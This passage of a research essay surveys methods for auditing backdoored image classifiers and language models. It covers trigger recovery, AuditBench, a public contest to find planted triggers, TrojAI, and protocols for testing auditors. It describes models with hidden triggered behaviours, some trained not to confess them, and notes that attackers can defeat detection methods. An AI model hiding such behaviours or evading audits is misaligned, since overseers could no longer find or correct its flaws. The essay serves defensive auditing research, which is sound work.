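Suppose the token "the" has a value of 9 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10, so it ranks above "the" despite its smaller raw value. In one of Khilar's models, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first.

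Khilar counted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and the method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all of them. The method handles fixed strings, and the auditor still has to work out the rest of the phrase. Restoring the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the changes to those weights reveal the trigger but aren't what makes it work. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

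### Audits without a list of suspects

The methods differ most in what the auditor must already have.

| Work | Needed besides the suspect model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | The backdoor response and a sparse autoencoder | Trigger recovery |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | The behaviour and a list of candidates | Trigger recovery |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and a way to score changes in behaviour | Model detection and trigger recovery |
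| Haselhorst and colleagues | A public model and ordinary prompts | Input flagging, with hints about the trigger |
| Khilar | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger recovery |

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An auditor can check the answer by adding that phrase to ordinary prompts, so a wrong answer does little harm.

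In a public contest in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited anyone to find the triggers for backdoors it had planted in three language models and a smaller warm-up model. Participants got none of the usual hints. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the participant tushard, relays the official result. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, though any mention of pi was often enough to activate the backdoor. Three people fully solved the first main model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

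Another participant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, identified the main models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. This participant made no progress with prompting or activations but got partial results from other methods that use the model's internals. The contest's success rate can't be calculated because the number of serious attempts is unknown, but the contest shows that triggers in large models can remain hidden despite a public search.

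In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also kept the hidden behaviour secret from the AI agent. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the agent sometimes used the tool too rarely, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it.

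These audits find behaviours rather than triggers, but the searches by Qin and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues need a known behaviour to start from. An auditor could therefore run an audit and then a search, though either step could fail. If the audit succeeded 58% of the time, as in the best AuditBench result, and the search 42%, as in the curvature scan, and the two were independent, the auditor would recover the trigger in about 24% of cases.

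## What would a better explanation method have to do?

Many of the successful audits depended on something an auditor rarely has, such as twelve normal networks, a photograph that already contains the trigger, or the response a backdoor produces. Others found only what a much simpler test would have found. A better method would depend less on things auditors rarely have and would find more than a simple test does.

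### A specification instead of normal models

Denain and Steinhardt point out a limit of their own framework. A large new model differs from every older one, so an auditor who uses older models as references will find it abnormal without learning whether anything is wrong with it. They suggest replacing "differs from normal models" with "deviates from a specification", meaning a statement of what the model should do. They give no example, but one for an image classifier might have two clauses:

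- At least 80% of a heatmap's total score falls inside the outline of the object.
- Replacing everything outside the outline with another background does not change the label.

Suppose the heatmap of the clean harvester has 85% of its score inside the outline, and the heatmap of the stamped one has 30%. The stamped photograph breaks the first clause. It also breaks the second, because replacing the background removes the yellow square and changes the label from "tench" to "harvester". The auditor can see this without using another network.

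The specification has gaps. Someone has to draw the outlines, and a trigger square stamped on the harvester's cab would satisfy both clauses. A normal classifier might also fail the first clause because the heatmap is inaccurate. Even the best method in Zhou and colleagues' test put only 69% of its score in the right region. The auditor would have to test some normal models to find out what percentage is realistic, and the specification was supposed to make that unnecessary. The second clause avoids this problem, but it tests behaviour, so it doesn't need an explanation. A heatmap could still help by suggesting which part of the background to replace first.

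With a specification, there is no need to tell a backdoor from a badly trained network that keeps mislabelling one kind of input, because both count as faults. Reese and colleagues found the two hard to distinguish, and such mislabelling caused many false alarms in the TrojAI programme.

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) test text classifiers against something close to a specification, which is that the reasons a model gives must have a basis in the text. The auditor asks a language model for a label and a short rationale or quotation, and a score called Groundedness Drift measures whether the answer stays grounded in the input. The method requires clean examples for calibration, but no trigger, normal models or access to the network's internals. Liu and Zou tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four common kinds of attack. With a threshold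 meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, it had a higher AUROC than every other detector in the comparison. The method can work even if the rationale describes the model's computation incorrectly, as long as the rationale becomes less grounded when the trigger is present.

### A repaired copy of the suspect

An auditor can also make a reference out of the suspect model. *Pick your Poison* describes a method with three steps:

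1. The auditor clones the network and trains the clone on a small set of trusted images. The training minimises the clone's errors + λ₁ · its internal similarity to the original + λ₂ · the distance between the two sets of weights. The clone therefore keeps its accuracy and most of its weights' values but represents images differently, which should disable behaviour that the trusted images don't call for.
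2. For each class, the auditor searches for a pattern that makes the original network predict that class while the repaired copy still gives the correct label.
3. Each class gets a score for how differently the two networks respond to its pattern. The highest score decides whether the model counts as backdoored.

A natural score is the share of images that the original assigns to the target class minus the share that the copy assigns to it. If the yellow square makes the original classify 99% of photographs as "tench" and the copy only 2%, the score is 0.97. A pattern that looks like an aeroplane might fool both networks, say 90% and 88% of the time, and would score only 0.02. Such patterns misled Neural Cleanse. The printed algorithm subtracts the copy's accuracy instead, which would give the yellow square a score near zero, so this is probably a notation error.

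The method separated backdoored ImageNet models from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for four of the six attacks, but only 0.55 and 0.63 for the other two. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. The ImageNet figures are imprecise because the researchers could train only a few networks for each setting. In tests with patch triggers, the method outperformed Neural Cleanse at every poisoning level. On larger models, however, it often detected the backdoor without reconstructing the trigger.

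If the repair left the backdoor fully intact, both networks would respond to the trigger and the score would stay low. But a partial repair may be enough. For CLIP, repairing the model with trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data did not remove most of the backdoors, yet the comparison still detected them reliably.

The same idea could work for heatmaps, with the auditor comparing the suspect network's heatmaps to those of the repaired copy. Repairing a clean network would change its heatmaps too, so the auditor would need to know how much change to expect. The auditor could estimate this by repairing the copy a second time and measuring how much its heatmaps change.

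### Flaws that affect few inputs

Averaging scores over a random sample can hide a flaw that affects only a few photographs. An auditor could instead average the scores within each class and take the highest average, or take the highest score of any single photograph.

The table describes an invented audit with ten classes and five photographs of each. A normal model's scores vary independently around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last row gives thresholds that each flag 1% of normal models, and the other rows give typical results.

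| Model | Average of all 50 | Highest class average | Highest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.45 |
| Every photograph scores 0.1 higher | **1.10** | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| One class scores 0.4 higher | 1.04 | **1.40** | 1.64 |
| One photograph scores 1.0 higher | 1.02 | 1.22 | **2.00** |
| Threshold | 1.07 | 1.28 | 1.71 |

Each rule typically detects one of the three flaws and misses the other two. The overall average works best for a slight change that affects everything, such as the side effect of heavy poisoning. Taking the highest-scoring photograph works best for a single very strange explanation.

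An auditor looking for rare flaws needs a higher threshold, because checking more scores gives more chances for one to be high by accident. With a threshold of two standard deviations above normal, the auditor would wrongly flag about 2% of normal models using the overall average, 21% using the class averages and 68% using the single photographs. An auditor who applies all three rules with the thresholds in the table wrongly flags at most 3% of normal models and catches all three kinds of flaw.

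A 1% false-alarm rate means flagging one normal model in a hundred, so setting such thresholds on real models takes far more than twelve reference models. No rule for combining scores helps if the explanations barely change, as seemed to happen in most of the missing-class tests.

### Finding more than a cheap test does

An explanation method should find something that simpler tests miss. Comparing predicted labels might flag stamped photographs about as well as heatmaps do, and checking per-class accuracy immediately reveals a missing class. Most attribution methods were little or no better than an edge detector at marking a patch.

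*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. Two models answered the same 1,000 prompts from real users, and the paper tests two ways of describing how their answers differed. The simple method has another language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups and summarises them. The other method runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

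The researchers tested each description on 500 new prompts:

frequency = share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears

accuracy = share of those prompts on which the description names the right model

The two methods did about equally well on both measures. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, both methods detected harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that the answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

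Both missed a model that implicitly assumed its user was female, because the assumption never showed in its answers to these prompts. Reading a model's internals could be worth the effort in cases like this. The sparse autoencoder in this study could not help because it processed only the answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools clearly helped uncover one hidden behaviour in AuditBench, scepticism of AI regulation. An agent with only a chat interface identified it in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But two tools that used only the model's outputs reached 15. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. When a tool made this model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led to the right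 answer in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

### Counterauditing

A method also has to keep working when a model's maker wants to mislead the auditor. An extended version of Liu and Zou's test improved the signal in such cases but did not fully solve the problem.

To find out whether a method meets any of these requirements, someone has to test it on models with known flaws. Denain and Steinhardt call this counterauditing, and consider it a necessary counterpart to ordinary audits. A sound protocol could look like this:

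1. Train two groups of normal models. Use one to set the threshold and the other to count false alarms. If none of 60 held-out models raises an alarm, the true rate is probably below 5%.
2. Vary the architecture and the training procedure among both normal and flawed models.
3. Plant several kinds of flaw, each in more than one way.
4. Check that the test inputs activate the flaw. Faulty trigger images may explain why Denain and Steinhardt's 2022 result for backdoors was wrong.
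5. Hide the answers from everyone who develops or runs the method, and give them separate models to practise on.
6. Run the simple tests on the same models.

TrojAI is the largest example. Reese and colleagues report that its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually divided them into training, test and final holdout sets. Competing teams submitted software that ran on models they could not see. Some image triggers were coloured shapes, and others were photo filters that changed the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. The test teams also put non-working copies of triggers into the training images so that a network could not learn to react to the shape alone.

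Controls like these can change what a result means. In one TrojAI experiment, linear probes could distinguish prompts with a trigger from clean ones even using the input to the network's first layer, before the model had computed anything, because the last word was enough to identify the triggered prompts. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with the same word, the probes did no better than chance on that input. They still worked on deeper layers, with an average best AUROC of 0.935.

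In another experiment, the researchers compared which sparse-autoencoder features were active with and without the trigger word "playfully". The overlap was smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one at several layers. The same thing happened with "talkative", a word that triggered nothing, so the smaller overlap was not specific to the trigger.

Recent audits follow different parts of the protocol:

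| | Normal models | Architectures | Ways of planting a flaw | Are the answers hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Steinhardt | Twelve, all serving as references | One | One for backdoors | No |
| Reese and colleagues | About half of the models | Many | Many | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None among the 56 targets | One for the main results | Two, each with two kinds of training against confession | From the AI agent |
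| Szablewski and colleagues | None among the targets, but a check for false matches between quirks | Two | Seven, plus copying from other models | From the AI investigator, for two of four tools |

All four checked that the flaws they planted worked. In one TrojAI round, for example, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues also excluded a group of models whose quirk showed in ordinary conversation.

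AuditBench shows why the models used to tune a tool should be separate from those used to test it. It tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, but its main results cover all 14 behaviours, including the six used in tuning. One of the 12 was the model sceptical of AI regulation, which is the paper's leading example of a sparse autoencoder helping.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Planted flaws may leave traces that natural ones do not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly finetuned language models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the finetuning, but when the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model finetuned on risky financial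 advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began promoting high-growth stocks.

An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts but no internal information did so for 39%. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this mixing, even with equal amounts of both kinds of text. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. They had adjusted the models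 to show their quirks equally often, whereas mixing weakened the planted beliefs in some of Minder and colleagues' models. The traces in Minder and colleagues' models may therefore have faded partly because the beliefs themselves were weaker.

*Would this change your answer?* tests tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A second model saw such conversations and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

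The researchers suggest this is because a planted quirk often stands out in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, but the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already, and the auditor has to learn that it caused the mistake. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included such a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

One reply to the objection is that failures on easy tests still count against a method, as Denain and Steinhardt argued about their own audit. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* accordingly treats planted backdoors as a basic sanity check. This reply holds only if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, which is less certain for models that have also been trained not to confess.

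Another reply is to make planted flaws more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues either built the flaw into a model's original training data or trained a new model on the answers of a "teacher" model that already had it. Activation oracles led to a correct identification only 5.6% of the time when the teacher had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suspect many planted flaws are easy to find because their training texts are written in an unnatural style, which a model trained on a teacher's ordinary answers does not pick up.

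Editing inputs, as in the variable-name example, gives known answers without planting anything. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars with a strong AI model. An image audit could do the same with an ordinary classifier by painting out the grass in photographs of cows, recording which labels change, and checking whether the heatmaps would have predicted those changes. This would still be a substitute for the real task, because an auditor who already knows which edit to try can make it without needing a heatmap.
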